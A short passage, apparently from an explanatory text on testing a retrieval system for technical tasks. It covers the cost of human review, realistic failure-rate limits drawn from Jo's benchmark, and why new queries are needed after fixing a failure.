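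Testing takes much longer when a person has to judge the results. Code can compare the displayed text with the approved text for 3,000 queries in minutes, but a technician who needs two minutes to decide whether each top result is right would take 100 hours. The limit also has to be realistic for the type of failure. In Jo's benchmark, the right task was missing from the top five for more than 8% of queries, so no test size could support a limit of 0.1% on that measure. A strict limit makes more sense for failures that code can prevent, such as altered text, outdated revisions and tasks that the filter should have removed.

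If a test reveals a failure and the developer fixes its cause, the developer can rerun the old queries to confirm that the fix works. Any new claim about the failure rate requires a fresh set of queries, because the developer has now adjusted the system to the old ones.
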